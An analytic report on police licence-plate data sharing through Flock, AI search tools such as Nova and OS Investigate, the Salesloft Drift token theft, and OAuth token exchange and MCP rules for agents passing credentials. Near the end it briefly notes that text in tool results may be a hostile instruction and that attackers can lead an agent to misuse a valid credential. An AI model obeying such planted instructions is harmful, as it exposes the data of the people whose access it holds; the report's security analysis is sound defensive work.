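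Renton police and Flock also disagree about how federal agencies got access. In *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (Kaste, 2025), a National Public Radio (NPR) report, Renton's deputy police chief says his department did not click a box to give federal agencies access, while a Flock spokesperson says the company has never opted an agency into sharing. NPR later added a correction because Flock had admitted making San Diego's data available to other California departments by mistake.

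Both sides could be right about Renton. If national lookup included federal users, a department might have turned it on for other police forces and given the Border Patrol access without ever selecting a federal agency. Flock Safety mentions in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) that it had removed federal agencies from state and national lookup, so they must have been included before. The absence of Border Patrol searches from the logs of Olympia, Lynnwood and Mount Vernon also fits this explanation, because such searches would probably appear there if the agency had been able to search every customer. This is still an inference, and settling the matter would take a dated history of each department's settings.

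### Searches run as favours

A national lookup leaves an entry in the log of every agency whose cameras it searches, so one city's log can show searches by police across the country. Researchers obtained such a log from Danville, Illinois, and shared it with reporters. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 statewide and national lookups that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. According to Reason magazine, these took place between 1 June 2024 and 5 May 2025. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE", "illegal immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". ICE had no contract with Flock at the time.

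The total may overcount or undercount the searches police ran as favours for ICE. It includes searches that police may have run for their own purposes and others for federal investigations unrelated to immigration, but it omits any favour that an officer logged as "investigation". Still, the figure shows that the practice went well beyond a few friendly officers.

In Washington, too, the logs of 19 agencies showed thousands of searches by police elsewhere in the country, with reasons such as "immigration" or "criminal alien". Of the agencies whose logs the researchers could read, only Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County had no recorded searches by the Border Patrol or by local police on immigration matters.

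### Why a limit on one agency may not bind the next

Several states already had laws against some of this sharing when the searches took place:

| State | Rule | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 34) | Police may share plate data only with "another public agency" | Recipient |
| Washington (Keep Washington Working Act) | Local police may not give federal authorities non-public information for immigration enforcement | Purpose |
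| Illinois | Out-of-state police must promise in writing not to use the data to enforce abortion or immigration laws | Purpose |
| Virginia | Police may use plate readers only for certain criminal matters | Purpose |

The University of Washington researchers think the Yakima County searches for ICE were almost certainly illegal under the 2019 Washington act. Whether an agency breaks that law by leaving a setting open is less clear. The Herald, a newspaper in Everett, reported that a state senator thought federal access violated the spirit of the law, if not the letter.

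A law that restricts the purpose of a search binds only the people under its jurisdiction. Suppose a Washington police department lets a Texas sheriff's office search its cameras. The department's officers have to follow Washington law, but the sheriff's officers work under Texas law and can help ICE search those cameras without breaking it. A memorandum of understanding also binds only the agencies that signed it, not a colleague who later asks one of them for a favour. Illinois tries to extend its rule by making outside agencies promise to follow it, but individual officers decide what to search for, and Danville's log contained immigration searches from across the country.

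In May 2025 police in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal. Sanders (2026) recounts in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* that the sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and that the search was about her safety. Later reporting found that officers had considered criminal charges. The reason recorded in the log in Prosser, Washington, was "had an abortion, search for female". Prosser's police had no chance to weigh either account before the search went through.

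A rule about recipients is easier to enforce, because anyone with access to the settings can see who is on the list. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the view that SB 34 rules out sharing with federal and out-of-state agencies, and the ACLU of Northern California commended that reading in its *Response to the Office of the Attorney General’s Information Bulletin* (2024). Bonta told Kaste that he had written to 20 police departments whose systems were open to police outside California. Most seemed surprised, and 19 of them changed their settings. (CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) puts the number of agencies contacted since June 2024 at 18.)

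The twentieth was El Cajon, near San Diego, which Bonta sued in October 2025. According to KGTV's *California AG Bonta sues El Cajon over sharing of license plate reader* data, he accuses the city of sharing with police in 26 states and with the federal government. El Cajon's city manager denies sharing with federal agencies but says the law lets the city share with police in other states. The dispute is partly about what counts as a public agency. Under existing law, as summarized in Plural Policy's *SB 274* (2025), the term includes the state, cities, counties and their agencies, which leaves some room to argue about whether other agencies count. The case was still in court in October 2026, as Coffey (2026) reports in *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta*.

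Bonta also suspects that federal agencies get El Cajon's data through police in states such as Texas, since officers had listed reasons like "ICE assist" for searching its cameras. Ending other states' access would stop that, but California officers could still search the data for federal agents as a favour. CalMatters found that police agencies across Southern California had repeatedly shared licence plate data with federal immigration agencies.

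### The case for sharing

Police defend wide access with examples from their own cases. An El Cajon lieutenant told inewsource (2025) that sharing with other states had helped police catch one suspect in Florida and another in Texas. In California, plate readers have helped police find suspected murderers and bank robbers and dozens of stolen cars within a year, according to Piedmont Exedra's *‘Don’t Flock me’*. Police groups there oppose tighter rules partly because old sightings have helped solve cold cases. These examples are good evidence that shared data can be useful, but they don't show whether police need to search each other's cameras at will or could manage with the slower method of requesting particular records.

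Flock says that customers own their data and decide who sees it. Its chief executive called sharing "a local decision" that was not his or Flock's to make. The company also points out, fairly, that police in Washington can lawfully work with federal agencies on crimes such as human trafficking, so not every federal search is a violation. But the argument from local choice only works if customers understand what they are choosing. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had been unaware of the access, and Bonta had the same impression of most of the departments he wrote to.

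### What separating federal users changed

After the Colorado discovery, Flock said it would put all federal users in a separate category and exclude them from statewide and national lookup. This should end the kind of access the Border Patrol had to the ten Washington departments, if national lookup was the cause and Flock classifies every federal user correctly. Agencies can check by searching their later logs for federal names.

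Flock's new category for federal users does not stop an agency from sharing with the Border Patrol one to one. It may make accidental sharing less likely, because it separates federal users from others and, according to a company statement quoted by CalMatters, sharing with them is off by default. But a federal label only helps if someone reads it, and Arlington, Washington, already had "US Border Patrol [Federal]" on its sharing list in July 2025, before Flock announced the category.

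Denying ICE direct access does little to prevent favours, in which local officers run searches for it from their own accounts. Flock has added filters that block searches for prohibited reasons in states that forbid them. The filters rely on the reason an officer types, so an officer can avoid the block on "immigration" by typing "investigation" instead. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* describes local and state police using the cameras to assist immigration authorities even though Flock gives ICE no direct access.

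Federal officers can also benefit from the cameras without searching them. Many agencies have Flock compare each passing plate with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles distributed by the FBI. EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group) found that one of these, the Immigration Violator list, contains only records entered by ICE. Some of the plates on it relate to warrants that ICE officers issue themselves, without a judge. If a local agency has selected the list, its officers, but not ICE, receive an alert when a listed car passes. The officers can then call ICE or stop the car. Police in Sparks, Nevada, used this list even though their published policy prohibited immigration enforcement with plate readers. Because ICE adds the plates in advance and needs no Flock account, moving federal accounts into another category has no effect on these alerts.

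### New laws and rulings in 2026

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), in force since 30 March, goes much further than Flock did. It bars agencies from using plate readers for immigration enforcement or to track protected health care. Only state and local agencies authorized under the act may have direct access to another agency's system, which rules out one-to-one sharing with the Border Patrol. Vendors must exclude unauthorized agencies from sharing by default and may not change sharing permissions "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency. The wording leaves it unclear whether a vendor could change permissions just by telling the agency.

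The act also covers favours, because an officer who deliberately searches for a purpose it doesn't allow, or passes on the results unlawfully, commits a gross misdemeanor. Agencies must record the purpose and case number of each search, keep the records for two years and audit them annually. They must also delete most sightings after 21 days, which limits how much anyone can ask for. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing a suspicious search. If an officer enters a real felony case number and passes the answer on by telephone, the log will look normal. It is also too early to know how well agencies comply, because they have until December 2027 to adopt a policy and submit their first annual report.

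Oregon's new law, signed a day after Washington's, lets residents sue companies that sell plate data or use it improperly (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). In California, a bill that would have restricted sharing with national databases by default and introduced random audits died at the end of August without a final vote. Californians may also find it harder to enforce their existing law, SB 34. In *Mata v. Digital Recognition Network*, an appeal court held that people suing under SB 34 must show actual harm, which is difficult when the complaint is that someone collected or shared a record of their movements. The ACLU and EFF have asked the state's supreme court to take the case (King, 2026, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*).

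Federal courts are considering whether police need a warrant to search plate records. Their answer could matter more for sharing than any state law, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, binds Texas sheriffs and federal agents as well as police in Washington. On 1 October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a warrantless Flock search in a drug case. A deputy had looked up a car because it had a California plate and received a month of its movements, including more than fifty sightings across several states. Hill relied heavily on a Supreme Court decision in June that limited police searches of phone location records (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*).

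Most courts have ruled the other way. In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning and found that the cameras record only snapshots of a car on a public road, according to Sanders. The disagreement is partly about whether to consider each camera alone or the combined records of many cameras. One camera takes a snapshot, but the Oklahoma deputy's single search drew on cameras in several states, and he could get a month of movements only because so many agencies had pooled their records. Hill's decision does not bind other courts, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. Nishar and Crocker (2026) report in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that a California trial court has also dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches in San Jose, and that EFF plans to appeal.

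## AI products that work through their customers' access

In the Washington and Danville logs, an officer decided what to search for and typed a reason. Police software companies are now adding AI tools that plan and run searches themselves, across several databases at once. These tools use the customer's existing access. Other organizations granted some of that access, probably with the customer's staff in mind. Companies outside policing similarly connect AI products to their email and sales records.

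### From a contract to a search

The county in the earlier example already had an account on the city's plate database when it bought an AI assistant. The assistant came to use that account in four steps:

1. The county signs a contract with the vendor, covering what the product does and how the vendor may handle the county's data. The city is not a party to the contract and may never see it.
2. A county administrator connects the product to the county's case files and dispatch system, and to its accounts on partners' databases.
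3. The vendor stores a password or token for each connection, so that the product can log in when nobody is at a keyboard.
4. An analyst asks a question. The product breaks it into separate searches, sends each one with the stored credential for that database, and combines the results.

The city is involved only in the fourth step, and what it can check then depends on whose permissions the product uses. If the product uses the analyst's permissions, it can reach only what she can. If it uses the county's shared account, it can reach everything the county can, so the vendor's software has to enforce any tighter limits on particular analysts. If it uses a vendor account with access to many customers' data, only the vendor's software keeps one customer out of another's records.

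Customers have trouble checking vendors' own access. Stanley and Yu (2026), in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, cite records obtained by a resident of Dunwoody, Georgia, indicating that Flock employees regularly watched live video from customers' cameras, including some at a Jewish community center. Flock says its employees see customer data only for support or maintenance, under tight controls. Stanley and Yu reply that a company that builds the software can also build ways to access it without leaving a trace that customers could see.

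### Nova

Nova, a Flock product, lets police search many kinds of records in one place. According to Flock Safety's *Correcting the Record* (2025), Flock supplies license plate sightings, public records and open-source intelligence (material anyone can find, such as public social media posts). A department can connect its own case files, dispatch records and jail data, and other agencies can agree to add theirs. When Berkeley, California, considered buying Nova in March 2026, the city manager told the council that it would provide "shared inter-agency data" (Buddenhagen, *Public Safety Technology*, 2026).

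Flock describes Nova as working with data that a department "already has access to". That is true of the department's own files, but for a partner's files it depends on what the partner agreed to. Permission for officers to look up a name doesn't obviously include permission to connect the whole database to a tool that compares it with several others.

Nova usually queries each database at the time of the search, which reduces the need for copies. A partner should therefore be able to stop further answers by closing the connection. But Nova has to present some credential to the partner's system, and Flock doesn't explain whose credential it is. Departments can choose which of their users see which kinds of data, so an officer's own limits probably apply within her department. However, the searching department sets those limits, and the partner whose records it searches may want stricter ones.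 Flock also keeps a permanent audit trail of everything users do in Nova, but doesn't mention whether partners can read it.

### Night Shift and OS Investigate

Night Shift can search while the officer is off duty. In *Amplified Intelligence*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), gives the example of an investigator who knows that thieves drive stolen goods across the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland each night. She describes the pattern, and Night Shift finds matching vehicles, runs further searches and prepares a list of leads before her next shift. Langley says it can search multiple databases and match records across jurisdictions.

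*Up close*, an article by Perry that Flock sponsored, describes a later demonstration in which Night Shift worked through Nova. Night Shift could search every connected Flock camera, pick out cars that were tailing a target and check arrest records. Because it works through Nova, it probably uses the same credentials as Nova, whatever those are. An officer who has gone home can't log in again for each search, so an overnight job needs either a token that stays valid while she is away or an account belonging to the department or Flock. Langley says a person can retrace every step Night Shift takes. That would help a court examine how police found a suspect, but it would help a partner agency only if that agency could see the steps too.

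In August 2026, WIRED reported on a newer version, which Flock now calls OS Investigate. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. The files, which contained its search forms and ready-made prompts, showed that the tool can connect plate sightings with case files, arrest records, 911 logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases.

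Of the prompts WIRED examined, 19 search for patterns, and 14 of those need no plate, name or physical description. One lists the vehicles that cameras in an area recorded most often during the previous two weeks, to find likely witnesses. Another finds any vehicle that stopped at three or more shops within three days. A third is a request to map the homes of people arrested more than twice in two years and produce a detailed "workup" on three of those people.

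Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described, but said that it was still developing the tool with a small group of police partners, that the features might change, and that the tool was separate from its plate reader product. Even a separate tool must have some way to reach plate sightings if it links them to case files. The files show what an officer could ask for, but they did not include the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers, which might limit what each officer can reach. It is therefore unclear from the files whose permissions the tool would use, or whether it would search the cameras of a city that had agreed only to share with the officer's department.

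### Whether old agreements cover automatic searches

There is a reasonable argument that if a county is allowed to search for a stolen car, it doesn't matter much whether an analyst or a program fills in the form. Some automation is also older than these products. The ACLU has described a Flock feature that alerts police when suspect vehicles appear in several states, and another that finds vehicles often seen together. An agency that shares plate data may have been contributing to automatic searches for some time.

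Pattern searches are harder to fit into agreements that call for a reason for each search. An officer looking for a stolen car can enter its case number, but a search for every vehicle that visited three shops in three days may not be tied to a case until the results come back. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, told WIRED that such tools would let officers go fishing for crimes. Some pattern searches do start with a case, and police may well run the witness search for a particular crime. An agreement could allow that search and still forbid pattern searches that begin without an incident.

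On 13 August 2026 Flock announced automatic lockouts for unusual activity and said that, by the end of the year, officers would have to attach case codes to searches. The Next Web points out that Flock designed these controls for searches that a person starts. A lockout meant to catch an officer running too many searches would need a different limit for a program that runs hundreds of searches overnight. It is also unclear whether one case code could cover all of those searches.

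Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed that San Diego's police signed a contract for Nova in December 2025 without the city's usual review of surveillance technology. The department considered Nova exempt because it would analyse data from technology the city had already approved. The city's privacy board learned of the contract from Axios. The contract offered data from other police agencies, although a police lieutenant said Nova would not have used plate reader data. The department never activated Nova and no longer plans to. But its reasoning could exempt many AI search tools, since they often work with data that officials approved before the tools existed.

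Public accounts of Flock's products don't show whether a partner can accept searches by officers but refuse those by AI tools, or whether the partner's log would distinguish between them. An agency that cares about the difference would need the sharing agreement to address it, and to specify whose name must appear on each search and whether the vendor may receive the results.

### How stolen tokens opened hundreds of companies' data

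Storing customers' credentials has a more immediate danger, which became clear in August 2025. The sales software company Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat product. According to The Record, companies typically connected Drift to Salesforce, a cloud service where they store customer data, to track their dealings with customers. Drift held tokens for these connections.

An attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. The Hacker News (2025) and The Record reported that the attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. In Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that from about 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to enter companies' Salesforce accounts, count the records there, and export large amounts of data. The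 attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services.

The attacker used genuine tokens, so the theft did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core software or on tricking Drift's language model. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

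Google's account gives no total of affected organizations, but the company told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 that might have been affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The figures are compatible because the larger one counts possible victims, and some affected companies may not have disclosed it publicly.

Customers' Salesforce logs listed activity under Drift's name even when the attacker was using its token. Google published the network addresses and software names the attacker had used so that customers could tell the two apart. The stolen records could also expose organizations that had never used Drift. For example, if a company had sent a password to a supplier in a support request, and the supplier kept the request in Salesforce, the attacker could find the password and try it.

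In 2026, a similar chain reached customers of Vercel, a company that hosts websites. NHIMG, which runs training on managing software credentials, traces it to malware that reportedly stole the credentials of an employee at Context.ai, the maker of an AI office product. The attacker used Context.ai's tokens to reach a Vercel employee's Google account, and then Vercel's internal systems. These systems held settings for customers' websites, and the attacker could read those that customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel says it has no evidence that the attacker read the sensitive ones. NHIMG highlights the AI tools that employees try on their own, and recommends that every connection to such tools have an owner, a review of its scope and an expiry date. Vercel's customers could have done little about the connection to Context.ai, because they had no dealings with that company.

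### Europe's rules for suppliers of suppliers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has rules for some of these chains. In its terms, a controller is an organization that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. Another company that the processor hires to do part of the work is usually called a sub-processor.

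Suppose a shop hires a firm to answer its customers' questions, and the firm wants to use an AI chat product. Article 28 gives the shop some control over this:

- The firm needs the shop's written authorization before it brings in the AI vendor. This can be specific to that vendor or general. If it is general, the firm must announce any planned addition or replacement so that the shop can object.
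- The firm's contract with the AI vendor must impose the same data protection obligations as its contract with the shop. These include following the shop's documented instructions, keeping the data secure and deleting or returning it when the service ends.
- If the AI vendor fails to meet those obligations, the firm remains fully liable to the shop for the failure.

The shop therefore gets some say over a company it has no contract with and can still hold the firm responsible. The city has less protection when the county connects an AI assistant. General authorization can weaken the shop's protection, though, because a shop that receives regular notices about new vendors may stop reading them. Article 28 also doesn't say what happens if the shop objects and the firm goes ahead.

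The rules on sub-processors also depend on who hired whom. Many companies chose both Salesforce and Drift and connected the two themselves. In those cases, Drift's owner worked directly for the customer and was not a sub-processor of Salesforce, so Article 28 would not make Salesforce liable for Drift's failures.

Partner agreements fit the rules less well. The county does not search the city's database on the city's behalf. It has its own investigations and decides what to look for, so under the GDPR's definitions it would be a controller too. Its AI vendor would need the county's authorization but not the city's. The city would have to secure any veto in its own agreement with the county. (This is only a comparison, since the GDPR does not govern American police, and the EU has a separate directive for police data.)

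### The terms in dispute in Berkeley

In the United States, much depends on what a city negotiates with its vendor. Berkeley's proposed agreement with Flock would have covered plate readers, video cameras, drones and Nova. The city's civilian oversight board read it in March 2026 and asked for nine amendments. The table compares Article 28 with four of the disputed terms, as described in the board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026).

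| | Article 28 | Proposed agreement | Board's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the service | Processor follows documented instructions on personal data | Flock may make upgrades it considers necessary (section 2.4) | City's written consent for changes to access, sharing or lookup |
| New companies in the chain | Sub-processors need authorization | Flock may transfer the agreement to a buyer without consent (section 11.3) | City's prior written consent |
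| Data after the contract ends | Processor deletes or returns personal data | Flock keeps a perpetual licence to anonymized data (section 4.3) | Deletion, including anonymized data, with written proof |
| Liability | First processor is fully liable for its sub-processors | Flock's liability stops at the previous 12 months' fees (section 9.1) | Higher limit, plus minimum penalties outside it |

City staff told the council in Buddenhagen's report that the city owned the anonymized data, while the board warned that Flock could use them forever. Both can be right, because an owner can license its data to others. It matters more whether the data are really anonymous. Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025), a separate set of terms, defines anonymized data as permanently stripped of identifying details. The board replied that plate scans with times and places are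 easy to link back to people. If the records still showed that one car left the same street each morning, someone might identify its owner without the plate. Article 28 of the GDPR might not settle this dispute either, because the GDPR doesn't apply to truly anonymous data.

They also disagreed about section 2.4. The board believed this clause had let Flock turn on wider sharing in Mountain View, California, and elsewhere without telling its customers. Buddenhagen reported that staff had contacted agencies with such problems and found that the cause was permissive default settings, not Flock overriding a customer's choice. Section 2.4 of another customer's contract (Flock Safety, 2025) bars updates that "materially change any terms or conditions". A city with that wording could argue that an update can't widen access if the contract promises to keep the data private, but the restriction would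 help little if the contract barely addresses access. The board's amendment would avoid the argument by requiring consent first, and it would probably also cover a new AI search tool.

The board also noted that Berkeley could leave early only if Flock went out of business or failed to fix a material breach within 30 days. None of the nine amendments covered data that other agencies might share with Berkeley through Nova. As the customer, Berkeley was negotiating to protect its own records, and those agencies had no part in the talks.

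Flock has also changed its standard terms, which apply to customers without a separately negotiated contract. Stanley found that the February 2026 version dropped a promise not to sell customer data and added a perpetual right to use the data to improve Flock's services. Flock said the changes were for clarity and did not alter core rights. It restored the promise in August. In *Building on Trust*, Flock's chief legal officer, Haley (2026), says that sharing customer data without permission under the contract or from the customer is now a breach on its face.

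The August terms also require customers to promise that they have the rights and permissions to give Flock their data. This is a reasonable requirement, since Flock can't read every agreement its customers have signed. A county that connects a partner's records, though, may be making this promise about an agreement written before anyone thought of AI searches. If the promise is wrong, Flock may have a claim against the county, but the partner's records will already have passed through the product.

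Customers can sometimes get better terms. The ACLU urges police departments to demand changes to Flock's standard agreement and says that Boston's police did so. On 7 May 2026, Berkeley's council voted 8–1 against going ahead with the full agreement (Berkeley City Council, 2026). It then voted 5–4 to authorize a 12-month extension of the plate reader contract and to have staff seek competing bids for every part of the proposed agreement, including plate readers. It also asked staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation, roughly four times the board's estimate of the most Flock would have owed under the proposed limit for a single program.

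## How agents pass credentials to tools and to other agents

Drift used a stored token to reach each customer's Salesforce account. In many newer systems, several agents share a job, and an agent that hands over work must also pass on access or help the next agent get it. The credential used at each step determines what the service at the end of the chain can check.

Suppose an analyst asks the county's assistant to summarise the case file on a stolen van. An orchestrating agent interprets her request and passes it to a sub-agent, which searches the county's case-file database. Surapani and colleagues sort the parties to such a request into five layers:

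| Layer | In this example | What it presents | What the receiver can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Analyst | Her county login | Who she is, but not which records her request covers |
| Operator | County | The rules and credentials it gave the assistant | Which tools the assistant may use, but not whether this analyst may use them all |
| Orchestrating agent | Program that divides up the work | Its own software identity, sometimes with a token for the analyst | Which program is calling, but not whether it has passed on all her instructions |
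| Sub-agent | Program that reads case files | A password, key or token for the database | Whether the credential is valid, but not always who made the request |
| Tool | Case-file database | The records it finds | Where the records came from, but not whether text in them is a hostile instruction |

The county's choices affect every step of the conversation, though the county takes no part in it. The analyst may ask for something that county policy forbids, or the county may have connected a tool that she has no right to use. A proper check must cover both her rights and the county's rules.

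Her login proves who she is but doesn't show what she has allowed the assistant to do. "Summarise the file on the stolen van" is a goal in plain English, and the orchestrating agent has to work out which records it covers. Surapani and colleagues discuss adding an "authorization envelope", a record that software can check. It would list the permitted operations, objects and recipients, and set limits on time and further delegation. An ordinary OAuth scope such as `files.read` names only an operation and a kind of resource.

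### Three ways to supply the credential

The simplest arrangement is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The county opens one account for the assistant, and all the assistant's agents use it. This has the same weaknesses as the county's shared login. A junior analyst may be able to reach senior analysts' files through the assistant. The agents' actions also all look the same in the logs, according to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly.

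Alternatively, the orchestrating agent can pass the analyst's own token to the sub-agent, which presents it to the database. The database can then apply her permissions, so a junior analyst can't use the assistant to open a restricted file. But the log shows only her name, not the agents' involvement. Both agents also hold a token that may allow far more than reading one file.

In the third arrangement, each agent gets a fresh token from an authorization server before the next step. The new token can name both the analyst and the agent, and it can be valid at only one service for about a minute. This adds a request at every step, and the authorization server has to be able to identify each agent, including any that exist for only a few seconds.

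| | Shared service account | User's token passed along | Fresh token for each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that apply | The account's | The user's, within the token's scope | Those the authorization server puts in the new token |
| Names the database can log | The account | The user | The user and the agents, if the token includes them |
| What a thief could do with it | Anything the account can do | Anything the token allows, at any service that accepts it | Use the named service until the token expires |
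| What it requires | One account | A service that accepts the user's token | An authorization server that recognises each agent |

A new agent also needs a way to prove its identity before it has a token. Surapani and colleagues recommend giving it a basic identity that shows only which software is running. The authorization server would grant access only after checking the user, the county's policy and the requested action. Otherwise, the starting credential could give access to everything.

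The agent services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers restrict an agent's tools or roles, according to Surapani and colleagues. However, the service that receives the call gets the agent's identity but not the limits that apply to the user's request.

### How token exchange works

OAuth, which let the printing service in Hardt's example work without a password, involves three pieces of software. The client is the program that wants access, the authorization server issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data and checks the tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry group that hosts MCP, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the resource server to a bouncer. Many tokens are short signed records of "claims", such as the user's identity and the expiry time. The signature reveals any alteration, but anyone who holds a plain OAuth token can use it.

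Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out a standard way for a program to trade one token for another. The request includes a subject token, which represents the person on whose behalf the program is acting. It can also include an actor token, which represents the program itself. The stolen van request would need two exchanges:

1. The orchestrating agent sends the county's authorization server the analyst's token as the subject token and its own as the actor token. It also names the service it wants to call, in this case the sub-agent, and the scope it needs.
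2. The server checks both tokens and the county's policy, then issues a token that names the analyst as the subject and the orchestrating agent as the actor.
3. The orchestrating agent presents that token to the sub-agent along with the task.
4. The sub-agent sends the token back to the authorization server as a new subject token, adds its own actor token, and asks for access to the case-file database.
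5. The server issues a second token, which the sub-agent presents to the database.

The claims in the second token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.county.example",
  "sub": "analyst@county.example",
  "aud": "https://casefiles.county.example",
  "scope": "read",
  "exp": 1796428860,
  "act": {
    "sub": "case-file-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrating-agent"
    }
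  }
}
```

The issuer (`iss`) is the county's authorization server, and the audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The expiry time (`exp`) is in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer `act` claim names the current actor, the sub-agent. The `act` claim inside it names the earlier actor, the orchestrating agent. A longer chain would add more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

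If a program leaves out the actor token, the new token can't record a delegation and makes the program look like the analyst. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Bucci and colleagues use the same word for lending someone a password, but an impersonation token can have a narrow scope and a short lifetime. Even when the request includes both tokens, the authorization server decides whether to name the actor in the new token, so getting a new token at each step doesn't guarantee a useful log.

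The analyst's original token can include an optional claim, `may_act`, that names the orchestrating agent as the program allowed to act for her. The server could then refuse an exchange by any other program. The server should also require the requesting program to prove its identity. Otherwise, anyone who stole one token could exchange it for others.

If the orchestrating agent makes one request for the `read` and `export` scopes at both the case-file database and the jail database, the request covers all four combinations, even if the job only involves reading from one and exporting from the other. Two separate requests would avoid this. Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one doesn't cancel the broad token, so it can remain usable.

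### Why the database can't act on earlier names

Under the standard, whoever receives the token must base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. The nested names of earlier actors are "informational only", so the database must not decide access by checking them as a delegation chain.

In the example, the database can base its decision on the analyst, the scope and the sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrating agent also reads tips from the public, and the county decides that requests passing through it should never reach juvenile records. The token includes the orchestrating agent's name, so an auditor could find it afterwards. But a database that follows the standard can't use that name to refuse the search.

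The authorization server can apply the county's rule earlier, when the sub-agent requests its token. The token the sub-agent submits still lists the orchestrating agent as the current actor, so the server can refuse the exchange or issue a token whose scope excludes juvenile records. It has to act then, because the new token will list the orchestrating agent only in its history.

This also affects the intersection rule, under which a request keeps only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. The database can't calculate the intersection from the nested names. The authorization server could instead narrow the scope at each exchange, so that the final scope reflects everyone's limits. The standard allows this but doesn't require it, so two servers that both follow the standard may give the last agent very different amounts of access.

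Relying on the history would be risky anyway. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the list of actors. If one server dropped the orchestrating agent's name, a database set to block requests with that name would let the request through. Prasad and colleagues propose six formats for the list, including ones that disclose all the actors, some of them or only the current one. Full disclosure would help an auditor most, but it would also reveal to every service which other programs the county uses.

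### What MCP requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies OAuth to the connection between an agent and a tool. The agent's software is the client, and an MCP server, which makes the tool available to agents, is the resource server. *Authorization* (2026), part of the protocol's 28 July revision, describes how they connect. The client first sends a request without a token. The MCP server rejects it and sends the client the information it needs to find the right authorization server. The user then approves access in a browser, and the client receives a token to send with every later request.

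The client must name the MCP server it wants to use when it asks for a token, and that server must reject any token meant for another service. A token for the case-file server should therefore not work at the jail database. This protection depends partly on the authorization server, which may not support tokens limited to one service, but the MCP server must still check.

MCP servers also may not accept or pass on any other tokens. If the case-file server has to call a separate records service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a different token, issued by that service's own authorization server, instead of passing along the user's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) already described this ban in June 2025, before the July revision.

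The current edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban on forwarding a client's token. If a server forwards the token, the records service may log the request under the wrong identity. A client that can use the token directly at the records service may also bypass the MCP server's limits on the number or type of requests. When several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use that token at the others.

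These rules have two large exceptions. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server can follow the protocol without any of these checks. The OAuth rules also don't apply to tools that an agent starts as programs on the same computer. Those tools usually take their credentials from the computer's settings.

An agent can also gain permissions during a job. Suppose the sub-agent has a token to read case files and tries to add a note. The server replies that the operation needs `write`, and the client should then ask for `read` and `write` together to keep the access it already had. The Agentic AI Foundation says this supports long tasks whose needs become clear only as the work proceeds. But the procedure has no step for giving up `write` once the note is finished, so a token can start with a suitably narrow scope and end up with a broad one.

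### What MCP leaves open between agents

The MCP rules cover one connection at a time. If the sub-agent runs as an MCP server, the orchestrating agent needs a token for it, and the sub-agent needs another for the case-file server. The ban prevents the sub-agent from reusing the first token, but it doesn't require the second to identify the analyst or the orchestrating agent. The sub-agent could comply by using a shared service account, and the case-file server couldn't tell who had made the request.

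The protocol also doesn't require the second token to be narrower than the first. The O'Reilly article describes an agent that receives a token and gives part of its job to a second agent, which passes some of that work to a third. According to the article, each later agent either reuses the original token, which gives it too much access, or has no token, which leaves no record. MCP forbids reuse of the token between its servers, but agents inside one program can still share it. The article's author is developing a rival kind of token for such chains and so has an interest in highlighting the gap, but the specification does leave these choices to developers.

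Even a perfect chain of tokens can't show that a particular search serves the analyst's request. The case-file server can confirm that the sub-agent is allowed to read files for her, but not that a given file is related to the van. An attacker can take advantage of this by getting an agent to misuse a valid credential.

### Requests that cross between organizations

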